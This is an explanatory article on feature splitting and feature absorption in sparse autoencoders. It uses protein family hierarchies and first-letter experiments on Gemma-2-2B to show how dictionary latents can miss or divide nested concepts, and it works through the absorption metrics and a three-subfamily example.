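# Feature splitting and absorption along biological hierarchies in sparse autoencoders

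## Nested biological categories and the units of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks down the internal activations of a larger one into simpler parts. An activation here is the list of numbers the larger network computes for one piece of its input, such as a word or an amino acid. The SAE reconstructs each list from only a few of its thousands of units, and researchers hope that each unit will represent one concept a person can name. Each unit is called a latent, and the full set is called the SAE's dictionary.

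Feature splitting and feature absorption are two ways a dictionary can distort a broad concept. In splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one and divide its cases among them. In absorption, the broad latent exists but does not activate on some of its cases, because a narrower latent supplies its direction there. Both concern nested concepts, where every instance of one concept (the child) is also an instance of another (the parent). Biology has many nested concepts. Proteins fall into subfamilies, families and superfamilies, and organisms into species, genera and phyla. Researchers have trained SAEs on models of protein sequences, of DNA and of text that contains species names. They repeatedly find a biological category spread over many latents, and must determine whether it is also spread out in the model or only in the dictionary.

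### How databases record protein relatives

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are called residues once in the chain. Most chains fold into one or more compact units called domains, which evolution has repeatedly copied and altered. The Structural Classification of Proteins – extended (SCOPe) sorts 344,851 domains of known structure by their relationships. *SCOPe* (Chandonia, Guan and colleagues, 2021) defines a family as a group of related proteins with similar sequences but typically distinct functions. A superfamily groups families that curators believe share an ancestor, based on common structure and function, even when no sequence similarity remains. Curators group superfamilies with similar structures but no convincing evidence of common descent into a fold, so the categories above the superfamily are based on shape rather than ancestry.

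InterPro, a European resource that classifies protein sequences, records subfamilies, for which SCOPe has no level. It collects "signatures", predictive models for recognising a kind of protein or a site within one, from specialist databases. Curators merge signatures that describe the same biological entity into one entry, and they link entries for small, functionally specific subfamilies to the entry for the larger family. Blum, Andreeva and colleagues (2024), in *InterPro*, count 84,588 signatures in release 101.0, with 69% of them merged into 45,899 entries. In an example from *InterPro in 2017*, the entry for glycerol kinases, which act on a single substrate, is a child of the entry for FGGY carbohydrate kinases, which act on a wider range.

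Pfam, one of the databases behind InterPro, groups proteins by sequence. Curators align representative members of a family and use the alignment to build a profile hidden Markov model, a statistical description of which amino acids occur at each position. Sequences that score above a threshold join the family, and families with a common origin form a clan. *The Pfam protein families database* (Paysan-Lafosse, Andreeva and colleagues, 2024) lists 21,979 families and 709 clans in release 37.0. It also explains that for some large superfamilies no single model can detect every member, so the curators build several and place them in one clan. They split these superfamilies for practical reasons, and nobody takes the number of models as evidence that a superfamily is not a single category. If a sparse autoencoder has several latents for one superfamily, that may not be evidence against a single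 category either.

The trypsin-like proteases make a good working example. Proteases (also called peptidases) cut other proteins, and this superfamily, the PA clan, includes the digestive enzymes trypsin and chymotrypsin. Most of its members cut with the same trio of residues, a histidine, an aspartate and a serine. Some viral members have a cysteine in place of the serine and keep the fold. RCSB PDB, a portal to the public archive of protein structures, lists these InterPro entries among those for one such protease:

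| InterPro entry | Type in InterPro | What it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Peptidase S1, PA clan (IPR009003) | Homologous superfamily | All the distant relatives |
| Peptidase S1A, chymotrypsin family (IPR001314) | Family | One branch of the superfamily |
| Peptidase S1 family, elastase subfamily (IPR050850) | Family | A narrower group of relatives |
| Serine proteases, trypsin domain (IPR001254) | Domain | The stretch of chain that does the cutting |
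| Trypsin family, histidine active site (IPR018114) | Active site | A few residues around the histidine |
| Trypsin family, serine active site (IPR033116) | Active site | A few residues around the serine |

CATH, another database of protein structures, places the superfamily in two broader structural categories, the architecture "beta barrel" and the class "mainly beta". EzCatDB's *Catalytic domain 2.40.10.10* gives this classification and lists 43 enzyme entries for the superfamily.

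These hierarchies do not line up exactly. When Chandonia and colleagues classified structures from 74 large Pfam families new to SCOPe, 33 became new families within an existing superfamily, while 22 contained at least one domain that needed a new fold. The nesting is not always perfect within one database either. *The SCOP database in 2020* allows a family to have a different fold from the rest of its superfamily if its structure has changed enough. The number of latents that match one superfamily therefore depends in part on which database defines the superfamily.

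Taxonomy nests organisms similarly. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* belongs to the genus *Escherichia*, the family Enterobacteriaceae, the order Enterobacterales, the class Gammaproteobacteria, the phylum Pseudomonadota and the domain Bacteria. ("Family" and "domain" have different meanings for proteins.) Containment is strict, since each species belongs to exactly one genus, but the ranks are conventions, and two genera can differ considerably in diversity. A taxonomic label also covers the whole organism and all its genes, whereas a protein family label covers a stretch of one chain. The two hierarchies can group the same proteins differently. Human and bovine trypsin are close relatives in the protein hierarchy but come from different orders of mammals, so a latent for "trypsins of cattle" would have one parent in each hierarchy.

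### Kind of, part of, same job

Three relations in this material are easy to confuse, and only one is between a child category and its parent. An elastase is a kind of PA clan protease, so anything true of the whole superfamily is true of it. A latent for elastases can therefore activate in place of a latent for the superfamily in cases where the superfamily latent should activate.

The active site, by contrast, is a part of the trypsin domain and not a kind of trypsin domain, because every working trypsin has one. In the collection of 530,601 annotated proteins described in *Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* (Calef, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the median superfamily region covers 137 residues, the median domain 127 and the median active site 12. The paper also points out that one residue can belong to several of these at once. The catalytic serine of trypsin lies in an active site, a domain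 and a superfamily region, so a latent that is active only on this serine will overlap with the labels for all three.

Counting the latents that overlap with a category can overstate feature splitting, because latents for different parts of a domain are not a result of splitting. If twelve latents overlap with "trypsin domain", some may respond to different kinds of trypsin, and so be active on different proteins. Others may respond to different parts of every trypsin, and so be active on the same proteins at different positions.

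The remaining relation is shared function. Subtilases, a family of proteases that includes the bacterial enzyme subtilisin, cut proteins with the same aspartate, serine and histidine as trypsin, but they have a different fold, with helices around a seven-stranded sheet. The description at RCSB PDB attributes the resemblance to independent, convergent evolution, so separate latents for trypsins and subtilases are not a sign of a split superfamily. Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers, which classify enzymes by the reaction they carry out, nevertheless put trypsin (3.4.21.4) and subtilisin (3.4.21.62) close together. Conversely, members of one Pfam family may differ in function, as *The Pfam protein families database in 2019* notes. EC classes do nest in the "kind of" sense (3.4.21.4 within 3.4.21), so a dictionary could split one of them. But a model that learns from sequences may never have learned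 the parent class, since its members need not resemble each other.

### What a protein language model computes for each residue

A protein language model is trained to predict masked amino acids, or residues, in natural sequences from the residues on both sides. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied the smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used model of this type from Meta. It has six layers, each of which outputs a vector of 320 numbers for every residue. The vector depends on the residue's context, so two serines in the same chain enter the model with the same embedding but leave with different ones.

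This training includes no superfamily labels, but family membership helps with the task because the amino acid that fits a gap depends on the kind of protein. Simon and Zou cite evidence that these models mainly store coevolutionary patterns, which are sets of positions whose amino acids have changed together over evolution. These patterns differ between families.

Cohn, Gumaste and colleagues (2026), in *PROTOCOL*, measured how well this holds for superfamilies. In one comparison, they used a 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model without further training. They averaged the residue vectors of each of 2,314 SCOPe sequences and, for each one, ranked the others by similarity. The nearest neighbour came from the same superfamily in 88% of cases, against 86% for MMseqs2, a standard sequence-alignment program. Among the nearest hundred, ESM-2 found 51% of the relatives that could have appeared there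 and MMseqs2 found 34%. ESM-2 therefore carries information about distant relationships that sequence alignment misses. However, neighbour searches cannot show that all members of a superfamily share a direction, because a model that stored each family separately, with a few similar families close by, would also do very well on the nearest neighbour and worse on the nearest hundred.

### Encoder, decoder and sparsity rule

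An SAE works on one vector at a time, so for a protein language model it works residue by residue. Write $x$ for an activation with $n$ numbers and $m$ for the width of the SAE, its number of latents. Following Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder turns the activation into $m$ latent activations, nearly all of them zero:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

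The decoder then adds up one vector per active latent:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that this latent contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The width usually exceeds $n$ by a large factor. Simon and Zou, for instance, used 10,240 latents for ESM-2's 320 numbers. Training minimises a loss of the form

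$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term measures reconstruction error, and $S$ penalises codes that are too active. Some designs also need the auxiliary term, which revives latents that have stopped activating.

Researchers want to limit L0, the average number of latents active on one input. A plain count gives no usable gradient (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), so SAE designs limit L0 in different ways. In a ReLU SAE, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and the penalty $S$ is the sum of the latent activations (the L1 norm). This penalty pushes activations below their proper size. The SAE could also lower the penalty without making the code any sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate. Fixing the decoder directions at length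 one prevents this.

A TopK SAE drops the sparsity penalty. For each input it keeps the $k$ largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero, so every residue gets the same number of latents regardless of how many it needs. BatchTopK instead keeps the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, so the number of latents can vary between inputs. On GPT-2 Small, an English language model, Bussmann and colleagues found that some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. At an average of 32 latents per input, BatchTopK's reconstructions were better than TopK's. Once the SAE is in use, the code for a protein should not depend on which other proteins are in the batch, so a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide selection. Bussmann and colleagues estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over many batches.

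All of these rules make active latents scarce, and none of them refers to biology. A sparse autoencoder can represent an elastase with two active latents, one for the superfamily and one for the subfamily, or with one latent whose decoder direction already contains both. Scarcity favors the single latent. This remains true under BatchTopK, which lets a particular residue have more active latents but does not change the average.

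Training also produces only one of several possible dictionaries. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs that differ only in their random initialization often share fewer than half of their latents, and that different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. A list of latents is therefore weak evidence, on its own, about how the model divides the world into categories.

### Probes, and twelve latents for one superfamily

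Researchers therefore compare latents with labels, usually with a probe. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations with labelled examples, here proteins inside and outside the PA clan. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied k-sparse probes, which may use at most $k$ units, to the neurons of language models. The same method works on the latents of an SAE. With $k = 1$ it finds the single best latent for a concept, and larger values show how much adding others helps.

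Two numbers describe the result. Precision is the share of the probe's positive calls that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Gurnee and colleagues interpret high precision with low recall as a possible sign that the unit represents something narrower than the concept, such as French nouns when the label is French text. High recall with low precision suggests that the unit represents a broader concept or several unrelated ones.

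A hypothetical superfamily has 1,200 proteins in twelve equal families, and a dictionary has one perfect latent for each family. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/12 for the superfamily, which gives an F1 of about 0.15. A researcher who requires an F1 above 0.5 will report that the dictionary has no latent for the superfamily. A k-sparse probe that uses six of the latents reaches an F1 of 0.67, and one that uses all twelve reaches 1.

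Such a comparison can mislead if the negative examples are too easy or if latent activations are pooled over the whole chain. The negatives have to include near misses. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe for politicians trained against random words may simply learn to recognise people. Similarly, a probe for the PA clan trained against random proteins may learn to recognise proteases in general, and adding subtilases to the negatives guards against this. Pooling is a problem because it makes a latent for one kind of trypsin harder to distinguish from a latent for one part of a trypsin. Researchers often take the mean or maximum over the chain anyway, since a superfamily label applies to a whole region while latents are active on single residues.

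Many latents usually match the same label. Simon and Zou matched up to 2,548 latents in a layer of ESM-2 to biological annotations, and those annotations covered at most 143 distinct concepts. If a researcher finds that twelve latents together match the PA clan but no single latent does, and has ruled out parts and shared function as explanations, they would still need to determine whether the spread is in the model or in the dictionary.

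The concept may be split, meaning that the model has one direction common to all PA clan proteases and the dictionary has divided their cases among narrower latents. It may be absorbed, meaning that a latent for the superfamily exists but doesn't activate on most of the members, because so many groups have their own latents that include the parent's direction. The superfamily latent then no longer counts as a match. The concept may instead be distributed, meaning that the model has no direction shared by all the members and the twelve latents describe the model accurately. Or relatedness may be continuous in the model, with proteins placed by degree of kinship along a curved surface that the latents divide into patches.

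A k-sparse probe's score alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because the probe takes the dictionary's latents as input. A low F1 for the best single latent and a high F1 for all twelve together would fit any of them. A linear probe on the model's own activations is more informative, but it can succeed by adding up twelve unrelated family directions, so its success is much stronger evidence of a shared direction if some of the families were absent from its training data. More than one possibility can also hold within a single superfamily. For example, a model might have a common direction for the cellular proteases of the PA clan but none that includes their viral relatives, and a dictionary could then split the cellular proteases even though the model represents them together.

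## How absorption was found and measured: the first-letter experiment

To catch a latent missing cases that it should cover, researchers need a concept with an undisputed answer for every input. The first letter of a word is such a concept, while biological categories seldom are, because databases draw their boundaries differently. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used first letters to identify feature absorption and coined the term. The paper opened the session *Oral 4A Language Model 2* at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in December 2025.

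Words and first letters are nested concepts. Every occurrence of "short" is an occurrence of a word starting with S, so "short" is a child of "starts with S", just as elastases are a child of the PA clan. The meaning of "short" has nothing to do with the letter S, so if a latent fires on other S-words but not on "short", the exception is unlikely to reflect a finer concept the model uses.

Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chanin and colleagues gave it prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the model's activations at the new word from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer takes as input and adds to. They trained a linear probe for each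 of the 26 letters on 80% of the tokens and kept the other 20% for testing. They took the latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on the same model, using widths of about 16,000 and 65,000.

For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe's direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Usually one latent stood out, or at most a couple. A k-sparse probe with $k = 1$ gave nearly the same results. No SAE's latents matched the linear probe's F1. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have low precision and high recall.

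The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the best L0 varies by letter. For rare letters such as Z, the sparsest SAEs did best.

### Latent 6510 and the word "short"

Latent 6510, in a layer 3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, looks like a detector for words starting with S. It has an F1 of 0.81 and activates on most of them, but not on "short". The model can spell "short", and the linear probe classifies it correctly from the same activations, so those activations encode its first letter.

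Another latent, 1085, is active on "short" instead. It responds to variants of this one word, including "SHORT", and a researcher reviewing its strongest examples would label it "short". But its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S. This is about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510, but latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

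A small overlap between two directions might be a coincidence that the model never uses. To test this, Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation, in which they set one latent's activation to zero and measured the effect on the model's answer. They scored the answer with

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

where $g_l$ is the model's raw score for letter $l$ and $y$ is the correct letter. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the SAE would not itself change the output. Latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6 on this score. Every other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

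This first ablation leaves a loophole. Zeroing latent 1085 removes everything the latent contributes, including whatever tells the model which word it is looking at, and a model that has lost the word can't spell it. So Chanin and colleagues repeated the ablation after removing the S component from the latent. If $d$ is the latent's decoder direction and $p$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, this leaves

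$$d' = d - (d \cdot p)\,p$$

Zeroing all of latent 1085 except its S component no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore relying on that small component to spell "short", and the much larger remainder made little difference.

The gaps also matter for changing a model's behaviour through its latents. In a further experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model give a wrong first letter by zeroing the latent for the true letter and activating the latent for another. The best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, had substantial success on average, but some tokens switched completely while others did not change at all. The edits worked better in SAEs with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000.

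### Why a gap lowers the training loss

Chanin and colleagues attribute these gaps to the sparsity penalty, and they tested this explanation on artificial data with known concepts. They represented four concepts as perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space and made each activation by adding the vectors of the concepts present in it. The first concept was present in 25% of the activations and the other three in 5% each. They then trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations.

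When the four concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent for each. Chanin and colleagues then made one change, so that the second concept (the child) occurred only when the first (the parent) was present. The child still occurred in 5% of activations, which was now a fifth of the parent's cases. The parent's latent kept the correct decoder direction, but its encoder acquired a negative component for the child. It therefore stopped activating whenever the child was present, and its recall fell to 0.8. The child's latent kept the correct encoder, but its decoder direction became the sum of parent and child. The two unrelated concepts were unaffected.

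*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, an earlier write-up of these experiments, reports that for an input containing both parent and child features, a single latent was active at 1.42. A faithful dictionary would have had two latents active at 1 each.

The paper's appendix proves that this arrangement lowers the loss. Write $s$ for the parent's direction and $c$ for the child's, both of length one and at right angles. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and give the two latents these encoder and decoder directions:

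| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $s - \delta c$ | $s$ |
| Child | $c$ | $c + \delta s$ |

If the input is $s$ alone, the parent's latent has an activation of 1 and the child's has 0, so the reconstruction is $s$. If the input is $s + c$, the parent's latent has an activation of $1 - \delta$ and the child's has 1. The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)\,s + (c + \delta s) = s + c$$

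which is exact for every value of $\delta$. The child never occurs without the parent, so there is no other case to check. Absorption costs nothing in reconstruction error, and only the sparsity penalty can distinguish one value of $\delta$ from another. If $q_{1}$ is the probability of parent and child together and $q_{0}$ the probability of the parent alone, the expected sum of activations is

$$q_{1}(2 - \delta) + q_{0}$$

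This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, at a rate of $q_{1}$, so complete absorption has the lowest loss whenever the child occurs at all.

The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as $\delta$ rises, which many SAEs forbid. The result still holds when the direction is fixed at length one, because the two activations on $s + c$ then add up to $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. A more serious limitation is that the proof compares only dictionaries of this one form. It shows that training favors moving from a faithful dictionary towards an absorbed one, but not that the absorbed one is the best of all possible dictionaries.

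*C²R* (2026) traces both splitting and absorption to the sparsity penalty being applied to each input separately. The penalty depends only on the latents active on each word, so nothing in the loss encourages an SAE to use the same latent for "starts with S" on both "short" and "snake".

### When absorption is only partial

Real activations are messier than the artificial ones, so Chanin and colleagues relaxed their assumptions one at a time. First they let the parent concept's strength vary slightly between inputs. A merged latent adds parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it can't follow these variations alone, and the parent's latent made up the difference. When parent and child were both at full strength, the parent's latent had an activation of 0.22. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent was inactive. They call this partial absorption, and a researcher who checks only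 whether the parent's latent is active would often miss it.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) examines a similar effect in trained SAEs. It distinguishes "hard" absorption, in which the parent's latent is inactive, from "soft" absorption, in which both latents are active but the parent's activates more weakly when the child's activates more strongly. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents must reconstruct the activations without the later ones, reduced the hard form but remained prone to the soft one.

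Next, Chanin and colleagues let the child occur without its parent 5% of the time, which weakened the absorption but did not remove it. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the parent's latent had an activation of 0.61 on inputs with both concepts, and it was inactive on them when the penalty was four times as strong. Absorption therefore does not require perfect nesting. This matters for proteins because a database can place every elastase in the PA clan while a model represents the superfamily clearly in some elastases and hardly at all in others.

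Absorption does not depend on the L1 penalty either. In a larger artificial example with twelve concepts, a BatchTopK SAE that could use an average of two latents per input showed the same pattern. This SAE has no L1 penalty, but merging parent and child frees one of its few active latents to represent something else, which improves the reconstruction.

An obvious remedy is to force each latent's encoder and decoder to use the same direction. This might work because, as the table above shows, the two directions are the same for both latents only if $\delta = 0$. It worked on the artificial data, even when the concepts outnumbered the dimensions and their directions had to overlap. But *Broken Latents* later reported that such SAEs still seemed to show absorption, or something like it, when trained on Gemma-2-2B. The remedy also failed on artificial data once there were fewer latents than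 true concepts. A real model may well have more concepts than any dictionary has latents, so the first artificial test was probably too easy.

The sparsity penalty can also have the opposite effect, in which the dictionary keeps the parent and loses the children. Confusingly, *HiPACE* (2026) calls this absorption too. It considers inputs with several children of one parent present at once, such as a text about apples, bananas and pears, and asks when one shared "fruit" latent is cheaper than a latent for each. With $r$ children present, and $\alpha$ for the size of what distinguishes each child from the parent, the costs are equal at a penalty weight of

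$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 r}{r-1}$$

Using a single shared latent avoids the penalty on $r - 1$ others, but the error from leaving out the differences grows with $\alpha^2 r$, so a penalty above $\lambda_c$ favours the shared latent. This situation should be rarer in protein models than in text, because a protein normally belongs to only one subfamily of a given superfamily.

### Counting splits and absorbed tokens

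After explaining the gap at "short", Chanin and colleagues wanted to know how common such gaps are. They first had to distinguish these gaps from ordinary feature splitting, which they regard as mostly harmless. In one layer 0 SAE, for instance, latent 7112 activates on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens starting with a capital "L". Together they cover the letter, and a researcher can easily find and name both.

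Chanin and colleagues detect splitting with k-sparse probes. They train a linear classifier on all the latents with an L1 penalty and keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights, for $k$ from 1 to 15. If going from $k$ to $k+1$ raises the F1 by more than 0.03, they count the additional latent as a split of the concept. They chose 0.03 as the middle of a range from 0.01 to 0.05 that worked about equally well. For the letter L, the second latent raised the F1 by about 0.08, and each one after that by less than 0.01. For N, adding latents after the first barely changed the F1.

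The absorption rate covers the cases that remain. Its calculation for one letter has four steps:

1. Use the k-sparse probes to find the main latents for the letter, meaning the best single latent and any that count as splits.
2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe correctly assigns to the letter but on which every main latent is inactive. If there are more than 200, draw 200 at random.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much ablating each latent would lower the score $m$. Integrated gradients, a faster approximation to ablation, supplies the estimate.
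4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the linear probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens the linear probe correctly assigns to the letter}}$$

Requiring the linear probe to be correct excludes tokens whose first letter the model doesn't represent clearly, since no latent could be expected to detect the letter there. The cosine threshold is mainly a quick way to discard latents unrelated to the letter. Most absorbing latents had similarities between 0.05 and 0.15, so any threshold between 0 and 0.05 gives much the same result. The required lead of 1.0 is stricter and limits the count to tokens on which a single latent clearly carries the first-letter information, although Chanin and colleagues judge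 that any value from 0.5 to 3.0 would have worked.

Other researchers have adopted both measures. *Tree SAE* (2026) also requires a latent to reach an F1 above 0.4 before it counts as representing a letter.

### The effects of width and L0

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. They also tested L1 and TopK SAEs they had trained themselves on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. It showed no obvious pattern across layers, and the letters affected varied greatly between SAEs. Splitting was also more frequent at a low L0.

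The artificial example suggests why width matters. A child can take over its parent's direction only if the dictionary has a latent for the child. An SAE with few latents may have none for "short", so the general S latent has to represent that word's first letter. A wider SAE can have latents for thousands of individual words, and each can stop the latent for its first letter from firing on that word. If this is right, making a dictionary wider to capture more subfamilies will also make its superfamily latents fail to fire on more of their members, though experiments with species names have prompted the claim that lost parents return at very large widths.

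The effect of L0 is easier to explain, since a tighter limit on active latents increases the benefit of using one fewer. But raising L0 does not solve the problem, because first-letter latents then activate on more of the right tokens and also on more of the wrong ones. Chanin and colleagues conclude that adjusting width and sparsity can reduce absorption but is unlikely to eliminate it.

They expect their absorption rate to be too low. The metric counts a token only if one latent dominates, so it misses cases in which several latents share the parent's direction. It also requires the main latents to be completely inactive, so it misses partial absorption. They accepted both restrictions because they wanted to establish that absorption happens at all, and a conservative count is enough for that.

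Because of the ablation step, the absorption rate can be measured only in layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B. At around layer 18, the model copies the letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where it gives its answer. After that, ablating a latent at the word's position has no effect, whether or not the latent has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in later layers. Ablation is also slow, and it requires a prompt that reliably gets the model to answer with a single token. A protein language model cannot be prompted to name a superfamily in this way, so measuring absorption with biological labels requires a version of the metric without ablation.

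### A score for shared and partial absorption

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned a measure that Chanin and colleagues had sketched in an appendix into a standard score in *SAEBench*, a benchmark with eight tests for SAEs. They had inspected individual cases and found that in some SAEs most absorption was partial, involved several absorbing latents, or both. Their score therefore measures what fraction of the parent's direction comes from latents other than the main ones.

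The main latents are the same as before, with the same threshold of 0.03. Let $a_i$ be the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $p$ the direction of the linear probe, with $d_i$ and $p$ both of length one. Then $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$ is the amount of the parent's direction that latent $i$ contributes. On a token that the linear probe classifies correctly, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p \; + \; \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

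where "main" stands for the main latents and "abs" for the absorbing ones. The score is zero if the main latents already supply as much of the parent's direction as the model's own activation contains. The SAE's overall score is the mean over all tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly. Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus this value, so that higher is better, which is easy to misread when comparing their charts with absorption rates.

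The score's settings limit which latents can count as absorbing. They include a minimum cosine similarity with the probe, a maximum number of latents, and a minimum share of the parent's direction that these latents must supply together. In the published results, Karvonen and colleagues set all of these so loosely that they exclude nothing, so any active latent outside the main set counts if its contribution along the probe is positive, however small. This captures absorption shared among many latents, but it can also pick up chance overlaps between unrelated directions. A low positive score is weaker evidence of absorption than a single token that passes Chanin and colleagues' ablation test.

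Without ablation, the score works at any layer and needs no prompt. Karvonen and colleagues applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, most of them on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with widths from 4,000 to 65,000 and L0 from 20 to 1,000. As in the earlier results, absorption fell as L0 rose and grew with width. It grew with width in all seven designs, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. ReLU SAEs had the worst absorption.

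The Gated SAE design preserved the model's behaviour better than the P-annealing design but had more absorption, so good reconstruction did not guarantee low absorption. This is expected from the proof, since absorbed and faithful dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well.

The patterns were substantially different on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent concepts such as spelling too weakly for tests of this kind. Similarly, if a model hardly represents a biological category such as a superfamily, a score based on a probe for that category is weak evidence about the dictionary.

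### A superfamily with three subfamilies

The same calculation applies to proteins. Suppose a model represents a superfamily by a unit vector $s$ and its three subfamilies by unit vectors $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, with all four at right angles to each other. The subfamilies contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the members. The model's activation for a member of subfamily $i$ is $s + c_i$. The superfamily is not a distributed concept here, because every member's activation includes $s$.

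A faithful dictionary has four latents, and each member activates two of them at 1 each. A subfamily could instead have one merged latent that points along $s + c_i$. This vector has a length of $\sqrt{2}$, so the merged latent reconstructs it exactly with an activation of about 1.41. Merging reduces L0 from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41.

In a second dictionary, only the 20% subfamily has a merged latent. The superfamily latent is then inactive on that subfamily's members, and its recall falls to 0.8, as in the artificial data. In a third dictionary, all three subfamilies have merged latents. The superfamily latent is then redundant, and its place in the dictionary can be used for another concept during training.

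A k-sparse probe gives the following results, assuming that it chooses the best latents at each step and that no latent activates outside the superfamily:

| Dictionary | Mean L0 per member | Mean L1 per member | F1, k = 1 | F1, k = 2 | F1, k = 3 | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20% subfamily merged | 1.8 | 1.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
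| All three merged | 1.0 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

For the third dictionary, precision is 1 in all three cases. The best single latent covers the largest subfamily, so recall is 0.5 and F1 is $2 \times 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67$. Adding the second subfamily raises recall to 0.8 and F1 to $2 \times 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.89$, and adding the third raises both to 1.

The absorption rate is zero in every row, even though the superfamily latent has disappeared from the third dictionary. This is because, in the first step of the calculation, the second and third latents raise the F1 by 0.22 and 0.11, far above the 0.03 threshold, so both count as splits and join the main latents. Every member of the superfamily then activates a main latent, so there are no missed cases to examine for absorption. The measure counts this as complete splitting, separately from absorption.

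The second dictionary has the same structure as latents 6510 and 1085, with a broad latent that has a gap and a narrow latent that fills it. Yet its absorption rate is also zero, because adding the narrow latent raises the F1 from 0.89 to 1, and an increase of 0.11 is enough for the merged latent to count as a split.

A subfamily counts as absorbed only if it is small. If its share of the superfamily is $t$ and the superfamily latent covers all the other members, adding the merged latent raises the F1 by $t/(2 - t)$, which is at most 0.03 only if $t$ is less than about 6%. For a subfamily with 4% of the members, the F1 rises from 0.98 to 1, which is too little for the merged latent to join the main latents. The absorption rate is then 0.04, provided that the ablation test confirms the merged latent's role. The cutoff is lower when the superfamily latent covers fewer members. If it covers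 only half of them, the merged latent for a subfamily with as little as 3.5% of the members will count as a split.

This was a minor issue for first letters, because a single word is a tiny fraction of all the words that start with S. But a subfamily can easily contain a fifth or half of its superfamily, so a researcher who reports only an absorption rate could find no absorption in a dictionary that has lost every superfamily latent.

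The *SAEBench* score misses the same cases because it uses the same method to find the main latents. It is also zero for all three dictionaries and 0.04 for the 4% subfamily. It differs from the original absorption rate only when absorption is partial. If the superfamily latent stays active at half strength on that 4%, and the subfamily's latent supplies the other half of $s$, the *SAEBench* score is 0.02 and the original rate is zero.

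A merged latent would also be harder to spot than the example suggests. Its cosine similarity with the superfamily direction is 0.71 in the example, but this drops if the part specific to the subfamily is stronger than the shared part. With a subfamily component eight times as long as $s$, the similarity is 0.12, the same as for latent 1085. The L1 saving also grows from 0.59 to 0.94, so the dictionary avoids nearly all of the L1 penalty for representing the superfamily. This might be the case for superfamilies whose members share little beyond a fold. Their latents would then be the most likely to develop gaps, and the latents filling those gaps would hardly resemble the superfamily direction.

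## Family-specific latents in ESM-2 and ESM C

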